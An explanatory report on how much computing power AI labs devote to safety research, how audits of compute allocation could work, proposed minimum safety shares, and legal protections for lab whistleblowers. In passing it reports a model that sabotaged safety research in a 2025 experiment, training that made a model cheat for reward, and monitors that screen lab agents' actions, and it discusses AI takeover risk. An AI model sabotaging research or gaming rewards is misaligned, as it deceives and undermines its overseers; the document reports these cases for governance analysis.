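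Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, also started from 1% but lowered it to about 0.3%. He argued that safety researchers are not a high-compute capabilities team, and that their work should be worth less to the company than what its other researchers do, or those researchers would already be doing it. He thought an unusually well-chosen group might get 1%, but saw no reason to assume that the ten would be well chosen. In reply, a defender of the scenario accepted that some of the ten would need more hustle and political skill than is usual among safety researchers.

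Another reader pointed out that 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised to devote to the Superalignment problem. That seems fair, since the pledge may have come to 2% or less of OpenAI's compute over the four years. A company that cares less about the problem seems unlikely to give more.

These percentages now represent much more money. You found that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and was spending at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's spending gives a sense of scale, though Anthropic is not the careless company the essay describes.

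| Share of compute | Argument for it | At Anthropic's 2023 spending | At its late-2026 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Shlegeris's scenario | $13 million a year | $1.2 billion a year |
| 1% | Ten of 1,000 researchers | $4.3 million a year | $400 million a year |
| 0.3% | Shah's estimate | $1.3 million a year | $120 million a year |

The lowest estimate of the team's share of compute in late 2026 is worth about nine times the highest estimate for 2023. The team would not get nine times as much research out of it, because experiments on the newest models have also become more expensive. Still, a small group with $120 million of compute a year could do a great deal.

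Shah did not think compute was the main obstacle. He wrote that useful safety work was possible with just 0.3% of the compute. His biggest objection was that "approximately zero useful things" have no effect on anyone else's workflow. Production systems are complicated, and the people who run them are reluctant to change anything that works. Even finding out what another team is doing means interrupting someone, because information spreads poorly in any fast-moving company of more than 1,000 people. Shah made an exception for monitoring the company's internal use of AI after the fact, which he thought would disturb people only a little.

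Shah's point about other people's time applies to any large company, so a small request can fail even when it needs almost no chips. On software, he may have been generalising from Google, whose systems are more complicated than most, as one reply argued. Anthropic made a related point about its own figures, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. The company cautioned that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so safety's share of compute does not directly measure the company's overall effort.

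### Which safety work companies have reason to fund

If teams win compute mainly by being useful to the company, some kinds of safety research should do much better than others. Delaney and colleagues tested roughly this in their 2024 review of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

They drew up 11 categories of research from published agendas and conversations with experts. They then searched the three companies' websites and an online archive of research papers for the companies' safety work. They read each paper's title and abstract, put it in the category that fitted best, and used a language model to check their sorting. The four largest categories held 69 of the 80 papers, five others held the remaining 11, and two were empty.

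Since companies do not publish everything, Delaney and colleagues also asked what a company would gain from each kind of work. They considered its reputation, compliance with present or future regulation, and the usefulness of its products. They deliberately left out the values of staff and leaders. All three companies were founded partly out of concern about large-scale AI risks, but the researchers could not tell how that concern would affect the choice between kinds of research, and they thought it might weaken as the money at stake grew.

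Training on human feedback does well on this analysis because it makes chatbots more helpful and protects the company's reputation by making them less likely to offend people. Debate between AI systems belongs to the same category but offered companies less, because it was too undeveloped to improve the products of 2024. This difference suggests that even within a well-funded field, companies have more reason to pay for methods that work now than for methods they might need for much more capable models.

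Delaney and colleagues identified three kinds of research with few or no papers, and did not expect companies' incentives to fund them to grow much. One was "model organisms of misalignment", in which researchers create a model that deceives or misbehaves so that they can test remedies on it. The others were the safety of many AI systems interacting, and attempts to build systems that are safe by design, for example with formal proofs about what they will do. They suggested that progress on all three might be slow without money or effort from governments, philanthropists or universities.

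Methods for controlling an AI system that its developer does not trust also had no papers, but Delaney and colleagues left them off this list. Companies have since gained a strong reason to want such methods, because they use AI agents on their own systems. IT之家 reports that Anthropic examined more than a billion decisions by its agents in August 2026 and found that its real-time monitor had blocked about 0.002% of their actions. Another system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read the 50 or so most serious. A company would want much of this monitoring just to stop its agents from damaging its own code.

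The forecast about model organisms now looks too pessimistic, at least for Anthropic. Delaney and colleagues had found one such paper from three companies in two and a half years. The selected work on Hubinger's forum profile includes several related studies from the first half of 2025 alone. In one, training a model on documents about cheating for reward made it more likely to cheat. In another, researchers tried to uncover a model's hidden objectives. Anthropic had given a team a mandate to find flaws in its methods, which seems to explain this work better than commercial usefulness does. The 2024 analysis had set aside that kind of influence.

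So the safety work that is easiest to fund is work the company would want anyway, and the rest depends much more on sponsors, rules and pledges. Work the company wants anyway can still make models safer, and it survives a change of leadership. But much of it would go ahead in a company with no particular concern about catastrophic risk, so a lab's total spending on safety overstates how much extra research its safety commitments have produced.

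Rewarding companies for safety compute could make this worse. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes moving compute from capability research to customers and other research, with independent auditors checking the figures. In its example, research outside capabilities grows from 4% to 11% of a company's compute. Safety teams would no longer have to win all of that compute piece by piece, but other teams would have a new reason to describe their projects as safety. Westover and Sheffield wanted their definition of capability research to work even when companies redescribe their activities to avoid it.

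### When AI systems do the research

Until recently, the size of a safety team limited how much compute it could use. A team of twenty can design, program and interpret only so many experiments in a week, so a manager could reasonably refuse it chips that would sit idle.

AI agents weaken that argument. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, although it did none of the measured work entirely on its own. One Anthropic researcher interviewed for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) said that writing code was no longer a bottleneck and that the remaining ones were ideas and compute.

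AI agents also run on chips. Parrack (2026) writes in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that more compute means more AI researchers as well as more experiments in parallel. A safety team that loses an argument over compute can therefore lose both its experiments and the AI researchers that would have run them. Estimates based on headcount, like the 1% in the dispute over Shlegeris's essay, make less sense when most researchers are programs.

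*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple formula in which progress is proportional to research labour raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by R&D compute raised to the power 0.45. If agents let a team do ten times as much work while its compute for experiments stays the same, progress rises by a factor of 10 to the power 0.55, or about 3.5. To make ten times as much progress, the team also needs ten times the compute.

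The formula describes software progress in general, and nobody knows how well it fits safety research. If it is roughly right, each improvement in agents makes extra compute more valuable to a safety team, and capability teams will want more for the same reason. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to increase its R&D compute in proportion to the help its researchers got from AI. A company can buy more chips, but a safety team usually has to persuade its employer to take them from someone else.

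Some evidence points against a general shortage. METR did not expect compute for experiments to become a significant bottleneck at Anthropic over the next twelve months. Tadepalli attributes this to Anthropic's ability to give research more of its compute. But METR's forecast covered the company as a whole, and safety teams could still be waiting for chips even if the company's research sped up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the forecast is hard for anyone else to examine.

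Compute will not be the main limit on every kind of safety work. A team without a good idea of what to test gains little from a thousand agents. The agents' work also has to be checked, because a model that sabotages safety research, as one did in Anthropic's 2025 experiment, could do more damage when it runs the research itself. Some of that checking needs people, and some needs other models and therefore more chips. According to EconoTimes, AI-driven research and development already used about 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute in one week of July 2026, twice the share that went to safety.

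## How much computing power does safety research get, and can outsiders check?

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its compute goes to safety research. It said the public should be able to track three things inside a frontier lab: how the lab divides its compute, how much of the research AI does, and how well people oversee the lab's agents. According to IT之家, safety research got about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July. In research that AI systems led, safety's share was about 12%.

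News accounts disagree about the second figure, 12%. EconoTimes reported it as the share of R&D compute used by AI-led work. IT之家 and PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a long Korean summary of the post, report it as safety's share of the AI-led work, which is probably right. If so, safety teams rely on agents more than their colleagues do, because the share of safety compute that went to AI-led work was twice the share for Anthropic's R&D compute overall.

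The six per cent of Anthropic's R&D compute that went to safety research cost $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion a year, if R&D took between half and three-quarters of the nearly $40 billion a year that the company was spending by the third quarter of 2026.

Anthropic calls the 6% conservative because it counted work that improves both safety and capability as capability research. This probably includes training methods that make Claude follow instructions more reliably, since they make the model both easier to control and easier to sell. Anthropic also left out the compute for its safety classifiers, the models that screen for misuse while Claude is running. Both choices lower the figure, which makes it harder to accuse the company of relabelling ordinary product work as safety. The true share could therefore be well above 6%, and Anthropic gave no upper estimate.

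A single week can't show a trend and may not be typical. If capability research used a third less compute because a large training run had just ended, safety's share would rise from 6% to almost 9% without the safety teams getting any more chips. Anthropic describes its measures as prototypes and expects the numbers to change if the labs agree to slow down, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has urged. The company also warns that compute is a poor measure of effort.

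Anthropic seems to have used an automated classifier to sort its workloads. PyTorchKR says that to check the result, an outsider would need published definitions of the categories and permission to rerun the classifier on a random sample of the work. Without these, readers have to trust that Anthropic chose reasonable definitions and applied them correctly.

### Several percentages from the same chips

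Safety research's share of computing power also depends on which total it is measured against. Larsen and Dean, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, give a sample disclosure in which a hypothetical lab uses 64% of its compute for capability research, 4% for other research, 4% for classifiers that check for misuse, and 19% to serve customers, while 7% sits idle. The remaining 2% also serves customers, but the lab later trains on the results, so Larsen and Dean add it to the capability total.

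| What counts as safety | What it is divided by | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|
| Other research (4) | All compute (100) | 4% |
| Other research (4) | Research compute (68) | 6% |
| Other research and classifiers (8) | All compute (100) | 8% |
| Other research and classifiers (8) | Research compute and classifiers (72) | 11% |
| Other research and an eighth of capability research (12) | Research compute (68) | 18% |

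The last row assumes that an eighth of the capability research also makes models safer and that the company counts all of it as safety work. Counting it this way triples safety's share of research compute, from 6% to 18%. A company could honestly report any number in the table, so readers learn very little from a percentage without its definitions. OpenAI's pledge of 20% had the same weakness.

Even the 4% in the example may overstate safety research's share. Larsen and Dean define other research as work that does little to advance capabilities, which is broader than work that makes models safer. Under Westover and Sheffield's proposed definition, other research could include narrow product development, such as a new interface for an existing model.

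Anthropic's 6% is a share of R&D compute, so it is most comparable to the second row of the table. OpenAI's figure of about 20% for monitoring, which Constantin reported in August, doesn't fit in the table because it is relative to the compute used to run the monitored models.

### What outsiders can see now

OpenAI has published two long reports on how AI is changing its research, but neither appears to give the share of computing power that goes to safety. The first, from September 2026, includes chip allocations for some of OpenAI's models. The second, *The jagged frontier*, from 18 November, measures how much OpenAI's staff use agents, what the agents cost compared with human labour, how researchers spend their time, and how many experiments they run.

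Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how this outside group estimates the compute that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) use for research and for running models. It estimates what each company uses instead of what it owns, because some of them rent most of their chips. The estimates give a rough total but do not separate safety research from the rest.

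Another approach is to measure how much of the labs' published output is about safety. The undated post *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* did this and found that safety's share had fallen markedly at Anthropic. Its author was surprised, and suggested that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company mostly dates from 2023. The author also suggested a more innocent explanation: safety's share of Anthropic's research may not have changed while its product teams had more to announce. Publication counts are therefore weak evidence about compute.

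Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, in a passage that Wheatley (2026) quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. That is true of total compute, since chips are physical objects that need buildings and electricity. Cloud providers can often also see whether a customer is training a model or running one. But Gan points out that it is harder to tell safety research from capability research, partly because good safety research can also make models more capable. Two teams may run nearly identical training jobs, one to find out why a model cheats and the other to raise its test scores, so someone has to look at what each job was for.

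Anthropic says it will embed evaluators from several independent organisations, who will monitor measures like these and have access to systems and data comparable to what its internal risk assessment teams have. METR's recent assessment of Anthropic suggests the benefits and limits of such access. METR saw a great deal of confidential material and could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and said it redacted heavily to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

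METR negotiated a useful safeguard, the right to say whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on what was missing. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR was assessing how fast Anthropic's research is moving, not auditing its compute, but a compute evaluator could work in a similar way, confirming a percentage without revealing the experiments behind it.

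### How an audit would work

Larsen and Dean published the most detailed plan for such an audit in November 2026. They call it verified compute allocation disclosure. A company would first have to log everything its chips do. Each entry would give the chip-hours, the chip type, the time and the person or account responsible. It would also include the code and data for a research job, or, for a job that runs a model, which model ran, how much text it processed and whether the results feed into training. If an AI agent started an experiment, the entry would identify the agent so that an auditor could trace the work back.

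Next, the company adds up the hours. Chips differ in power, so it converts them into a common unit, such as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s. It then uses AI classifiers and human reviewers to sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. Any job that improves capabilities at all counts as capability work, even if it also improves safety. The company also has to estimate how much of its compute is idle, including spare machines and new racks that it hasn't switched on.

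The company then publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It explains its method, estimates its error rate and lists any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of projects it did not class as capability work. Larsen and Dean suggest sampling 30 projects, with larger ones more likely to be picked.

The random sample could be quite a strong check, provided that companies describe their projects honestly and readers can recognise capability research disguised as safety research. If disguised projects make up 10% of the compute outside capability work, a sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one. At 5% the chance is 79%, and at 2% it is 45%. A company that cheated a little might get through one disclosure undetected, but would find it hard to keep this up for a year.

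In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) says an independent auditor has to verify that the visible chips are doing what the company claims and that there are no other chips out of sight. The second task is difficult because a lab can use computing power it doesn't own. For example, it could get another company's AI model to do its research.

Larsen and Dean admit that their basic method would not be good enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that an auditor who took extra measures could still limit the error to about 6%. If this means 6% of all compute, the audit would easily show whether capability research had fallen from 64% to 19%. It would be much less useful for checking safety research, because the margin of error would be larger than safety's 4% share in the example. A check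 on that share would have to rely more on the sampled projects.

Larsen and Dean say the system could also fail if executives lied or employees hid work from their own leadership. They worry most about problems that don't need outright deception. A company might drift towards whatever makes its numbers look good, by moving work to outside computers or by being generous about which capability research counts as safety research. They want each report to state that the company is not doing these things, and they want false statements to have consequences. Companies could start by putting the disclosure in the safety framework they publish under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. Later it could go into financial reports or become a legal requirement. Larsen and Dean expect that chief executives and boards who face real liability would check the numbers carefully, which seems plausible.

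Lifland notes that a slowdown could work even if only the auditors saw the figures. Their access would be enough to enforce a rule, but the public would still not know how much compute safety research gets.

### From publishing the numbers to limiting them

Larsen and Dean want these disclosures mainly so companies can show they are limiting capability research. In their example of a slowdown, capability research falls from 64% of compute to 19%. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, whose share rises from 19% to 51%. Classifiers and other research each rise from 4% to 11%.

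Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capability compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. They mean a period of very fast progress once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. They don't think one year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up more lasting controls. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any particular detail. The January start was only about six weeks away when they published, so the estimate is more useful as a measure of what a cap could do than as a forecast.

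Tadepalli offers some support for limiting research compute. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up in Anthropic's research to AI itself, but Tadepalli argues that the share falls below 50% after accounting for the extra compute the company probably gave its researchers as AI made them more productive. Under Tadepalli's formula for research progress, a cap that cut capability research from 64% to 19% of total compute would slow it to about 58% of its former speed if it kept all its labour. The speed would fall to about 30% if its AI labour shrank in the same proportion, because agents need chips too. Some of the slowdown would wear off in both cases, because the total number of chips keeps growing.

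A simpler rule would delay the training of large new models without restricting research. Lifland thinks this would be much less effective. Researchers would keep finding better methods that nobody was yet allowed to use at full scale, and capabilities could jump when the next training run began. Rivals might steal the unused methods before then. A cap on research compute slows the search for those methods, but it needs a much more intrusive audit.

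The cap could also discourage some safety work. Westover and Sheffield considered counting all work as capability work, which would be the simplest definition and the hardest to evade. They rejected it because companies should be able to spend the rest of their compute on safety, and chose to count only doubtful cases as capability work. But this still puts mixed work under the cap. If training a model to be more honest also makes it more useful, that training has to compete with pure capability research for the capped compute. Safety teams now have to choose commercially useful projects to win chips, but the cap would give them a reason to avoid such projects.

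### Who should give up the compute?

Larsen and Dean would take compute from capability research and give most of it to customers. Gan instead asks whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research. Gan's model covers the period from when AI can automate coding to when it outperforms top experts. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, with 50% of compute going to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

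Throughout this period there is a risk that people irreversibly lose control of AI. Part of the risk builds up each month a dangerous model is in use, and part comes with each step to a more capable model. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both parts from then on. A regulator tries to minimise the total risk, but can reduce customers' service only by a limited amount and can't delay any advance by more than 12 months. The time limit represents competition from a rival that could overtake the lab.

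If the extra compute for safety research comes from the share that serves customers, new models arrive on the same dates, but customers have less computing power in the meantime. If it comes from capability research, progress slows. Safety researchers then have more time before each new level of capability, but the world also spends longer with each dangerous model. Customers wait longer for better models, and they also wait for the chips that capability research will no longer need once the period is over.

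The better choice of whose compute to take depends largely on what happens to the chips that capability research frees. In the main version of the model, customers should give up compute if they will have more than 63.5% of the total after the period ends. If they can use everything that capability research frees, their share rises from 45% to 95%. They would then lose a lot from a delay, and taking some of their compute now is the smaller loss. If they can use none of it, their share stays at 45%, and capability research should give up compute as well.

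Capability research becomes the better source of compute for safety once it starts with more than 64% of the total, even if customers could use every chip it gives up. Gan notes that in one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers. Not all of that was capability research, but the 50% share that the main version assumes for it may well be too low for a real lab. The case for taking compute from capability research is also stronger when the safety programme is more ambitious, because each further cut to customers' compute hurts them more than the last.

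Gan then estimates how much the extra compute would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Customers would give up services worth 11.5% of what they would otherwise have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. Safety research would get more of its extra compute early on, when what it learns can protect against more of the remaining danger. This would lower a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed to 51%, and a 25% chance to 14%. Letting the regulator cut capability research too would lower either result by less than one further percentage point.

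In both results, the extra safety research cuts the total danger roughly in half. Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), shows that the model calculates the probability of catastrophe as 1 − e^(−H), where H is the danger added up over the whole period. When the probability falls from 75% to 51%, H falls from 1.39 to 0.71. When it falls from 25% to 14%, H falls from 0.29 to 0.15.

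The halving follows from an assumption about how quickly compute turns into useful safety knowledge. The companion paper says nobody has measured that rate, so the model isn't evidence that safety research is this effective. The rate might be higher now than it was a few years ago, as Amodei has argued, or many of the methods might fail on much more capable models. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan presents the results as a scenario built on judgements about risk, so quoting them as forecasts would be misleading.

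Gan's comparison between the two sources of compute is more useful, because it holds whether the starting risk is 75% or 25%. But it assumes that there is a single lab, that a regulator can control how the lab divides its chips, and that the danger stops depending on that division once AI outperforms the experts. A company that expects to need a lot of safety research after that point would have less reason to follow Gan's schedule.

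### Proposed minimum shares

Calls for a fixed minimum predate these models. In 2024, according to Gan, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% two years later was less than a fifth of that. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because budgets also include salaries, "ethical use" is broader than safety research, and the company's figure excludes its mixed work and its classifiers. But these would have to add a great deal to close the gap. In Larsen and Dean's first example, even counting an eighth of capability research as safety gives only 18%.

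The slowdown in the same proposal does reach the target of a third. Other research gets 11% of all compute and capability research gets 19%, so other research has about 37% of research compute. Part of that increase comes from shrinking capability research. If other research stayed at 4% of all compute while capability research fell to 19%, its share of research compute would still rise from 6% to 17%. A company could therefore move a long way towards the target without giving its safety researchers any more compute.

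The AI Futures Project has also proposed minimum shares of computing power for safety research that outsiders can inspect, according to Gan. In August, its members had begun publishing ideas for slowing down US companies. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called these ideas tentative in *How to pace the US frontier* and said they had spent most of a week on them.

A LessWrong user, ptd (2026), made a more modest proposal in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*. The ECI, or Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many tests of AI into one score. ptd considers the most damaging AI attack so far to be a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. It cost $3 to 6 billion, and the strongest public model at the time scored 169. ptd assumes that the danger from AI doubles with every five points. At that rate, the damage would match the Chernobyl nuclear disaster's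 cost of about $700 billion after seven or eight doublings, at a score of roughly 203 to 208.

The 25% figure comes from nuclear power stations, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30% of construction costs. Nuclear engineers mostly know what that money has to buy, such as containment buildings and backup cooling. Nobody yet knows what a given amount of alignment research has to include, so the analogy gives little reason to choose 25% over 10% or 50%. ptd admits that the calculation is heavily simplified and that 25% is obviously too little so close to AI that outperforms top experts, which the AI Futures Project's model places at about 210. The argument for 25% is mainly political. Companies might accept a specific, moderate commitment now, and it would set a precedent for stricter ones.

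Such a commitment would need to specify what the 25% is measured against, such as research compute or all compute. In Larsen and Dean's slowdown, other research would get 37% of research compute but only 11% of all compute, so it would meet the threshold only on the first measure. Adding the classifiers would bring it to 22% of all compute, still below 25%.

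## What can a safety researcher say in public, and what protects them?

Outsiders depend heavily on a lab's own staff to check its safety claims, including its claims about compute. Staff know which requests for chips a manager refused and which warnings nobody answered. But most of them have promised to keep company information confidential, and the law protects them only if they report certain kinds of danger to certain people.

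### From an internal memo to testimony

The least risky way to object is to write to a manager. A memo can contain everything the researcher knows because it stays inside the company, but executives can easily ignore it. According to a letter from members of Congress described in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, two employees warned OpenAI executives months before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that they had to test quickly to keep to the release schedule.

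Internal objections can still be risky. In early 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. The company said she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false" (KFGO, *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*). *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that this warns everyone still at the company. Outsiders also cannot rule out OpenAI's explanation.

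A hotline or a board committee lets a researcher raise a concern without going through their manager, sometimes anonymously. OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Directors can overrule executives, but they get most of their information about the company from them. Anonymity offers little protection on a small team, where the details of a complaint may show who wrote it.

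A researcher can take a concern outside the company by contacting an external evaluator. The evaluator may see confidential data under contract and can publish a conclusion without naming the researcher. It also has the expertise to judge a technical worry that a director might not understand. The researcher is still at risk, because the company decides afterwards whether a particular message was part of the agreed work.

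Researchers can also post publicly while still employed. They can safely give opinions and discuss published facts, but can reveal little that is new. On 10 September 2026 Mikita Balesni, then at OpenAI, wrote that he saw a more than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans. The next day his colleague Tomek Korbak posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported both posts three weeks later, after OpenAI had dismissed both researchers.

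People who resign can be blunter, as Jan Leike was about OpenAI and Jacob Coxon was on leaving Anthropic in September 2026. But they give up their salary, their unvested shares and their inside knowledge of what the company does next. They usually still have a duty of confidentiality, so their resignation statements tend to contain judgements rather than documents. One researcher who left OpenAI in early 2026 wrote in the New York Times that its new advertising strategy could lead to manipulating users. She could argue this without revealing secrets because the strategy was public.

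An open letter spreads the risk over many people. In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed one about the right to warn the public. All four current OpenAI employees among them signed anonymously. In 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier labs signed a letter asking for the ability to slow AI development, according to the blogger Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Signing a letter that an employer supports takes less courage than signing one that accuses it, so the larger number is only weak evidence that staff have become freer to criticise.

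A researcher who reports to a regulator can include confidential documents. A federal law gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official in order to report a suspected breach of the law. In July 2024 anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers said they had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, about the company's agreements with its staff. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) reported that the complaint called some of those agreements illegal. Such reports stay private unless the regulator acts or the whistleblower also tells the press.

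Testimony is the most exposed channel, because witnesses speak under their own names, sometimes under oath, and are questioned by lawyers or politicians. It can also bring out facts that nobody could safely post. William Saunders, formerly of the Superalignment team, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers at OpenAI could have bypassed its access controls and stolen its most advanced models. A contract generally cannot stop someone from answering truthfully under a subpoena, a legal order to give evidence. Fortune reported that a group of former staff also went to court without a subpoena, filing a brief that opposed OpenAI's restructuring into a more conventional company.

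Researchers sometimes have more legal protection when they use a more exposed channel. The law protects a confidential report to a state attorney general much more strongly than a private chat with an outside evaluator, although the chat may feel much less dramatic to the researcher.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI could penalise former staff financially for criticising it. The company paid employees partly in profit participation units, which entitled them to a portion of future profits and which they treated much like shares. Vested units appeared to belong to the employee permanently.

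Departing employees received a further contract, called a general release. It included a non-disparagement clause, a broad promise not to interfere with the company, and an obligation to keep the release confidential. Anyone who didn't sign within sixty days lost their units, including the vested ones. Even those who signed remained under some pressure, because they could sell their units only at events that OpenAI organised, usually once a year, and the company could refuse to let them take part. A journalist summarising the terms, quoted in *Recent OpenAI departures*, said this left former employees constantly worried about being shut out.

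The agreement was hard to expose because people who signed it had promised not to discuss it. Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign, risking vested equity that Sayidali and colleagues put at nearly $2 million. Vox published the terms on 17 May, days after Leike and Ilya Sutskever left, when many people were wondering why so few former staff would explain their departures.

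Sam Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said that the clause should never have been in the documents, that he had not known about it, and that it embarrassed him. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. He may not have read them closely, since chief executives sign a lot of paperwork, but his signature made his explanation much harder to accept.

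Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units. It also released them from their non-disparagement clauses, except where the company had made the same promise in return. Kokotajlo kept his equity. OpenAI withdrew the terms only after a journalist had published them. It never carried out the threat to cancel units, but people had kept quiet rather than risk losing them.

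The withdrawal left ordinary confidentiality agreements in place. The complaint to the SEC alleged further problems, including terms that required staff to give up their right to a whistleblower's reward and to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI said its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. Five senators also asked Altman about these agreements that summer, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*.

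### The "Right to Warn" letter

The open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* was published in June 2024, less than a month after the Vox article. Its signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. In the letter, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* printed in full, they asked AI companies to accept four principles.

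Under the first principle, a company would not use contracts to forbid criticism about risks, or punish critics by interfering with their vested pay. OpenAI had largely met this demand before the letter appeared. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. In its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised not to impose such clauses in a way that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns.

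Under the second principle, companies would give staff a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Companies have adopted about a third of this. OpenAI has a hotline and Anthropic has an internal reporting process. Both accept anonymous reports, but the reports go to the company itself. No frontier lab is known to offer its staff an anonymous line to an outside evaluator.

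The third principle is a "culture of open criticism", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Staff could raise concerns about risk publicly or with any of those other bodies, as long as they protected trade secrets. A company can easily endorse such a culture, but it is difficult to measure. Korbak's September 2026 post is some evidence that OpenAI allowed such criticism, at least in the form of opinions.

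Under the fourth principle, which goes furthest, a company would not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. No frontier lab is known to have accepted this principle.

Joshua Achiam, who later led OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, objected strongly to the letter at the time. He thought whistleblower protection was sensible in general, but he argued that disclosing a frontier lab's confidential information could itself be dangerous, and that the letter would let safety staff decide for themselves when to do so. He also warned that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if they expected those researchers to go public later. That would be a serious loss. Under the letter's terms, staff should first use an adequate anonymous process where one exists, which partly answers the objection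 but leaves open who decides that the process has failed.

CASMI's *The Open Letter* made a different complaint, that the signatories focused on contracts when they should have told the public about the dangers. But the signatories were asking for permission to do that, and some could not have described the dangers in detail without breaking those contracts.

### What the law protects

California law lets most employers dismiss staff for any reason the law does not specifically forbid. So to be protected from dismissal, a safety researcher there needs a statute that covers both what they disclose and whom they tell. The table compares one state law, one federal bill and the European Union's rules.

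| | Who is covered | What kind of danger counts | Whom they may tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 itself | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with authority to investigate |
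| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill | People who work for AI companies | A substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, or a breach of federal law | Federal officials, Congress, and people in charge inside the company |
| EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive, together since August 2026 | Anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors, former staff and job applicants | A breach of the AI Act | The company, national authorities and EU bodies, and in some cases the public |

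SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Suppose a researcher had noticed in June 2026 that OpenAI's test environment had security gaps. A break-in at one company might well cost far less than $1 billion, so a warning about the gaps might not meet this definition unless the researcher reasonably expected the damage to spread.

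The researcher could have reported a breach of SB 53, which is the other ground for protection. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids them to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A report that a company was ignoring its own framework could therefore qualify without anyone having to predict 50 casualties. This makes the law somewhat wider than Sayidali and colleagues suggest, since they discuss only the catastrophic threshold. An older California law also protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of state or federal law to the government or to their managers.

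SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If a dismissed employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps the employee, because the company holds most of the records. But late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened some of the safeguards, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An engineer on a product team who comes across a serious danger may not be covered.

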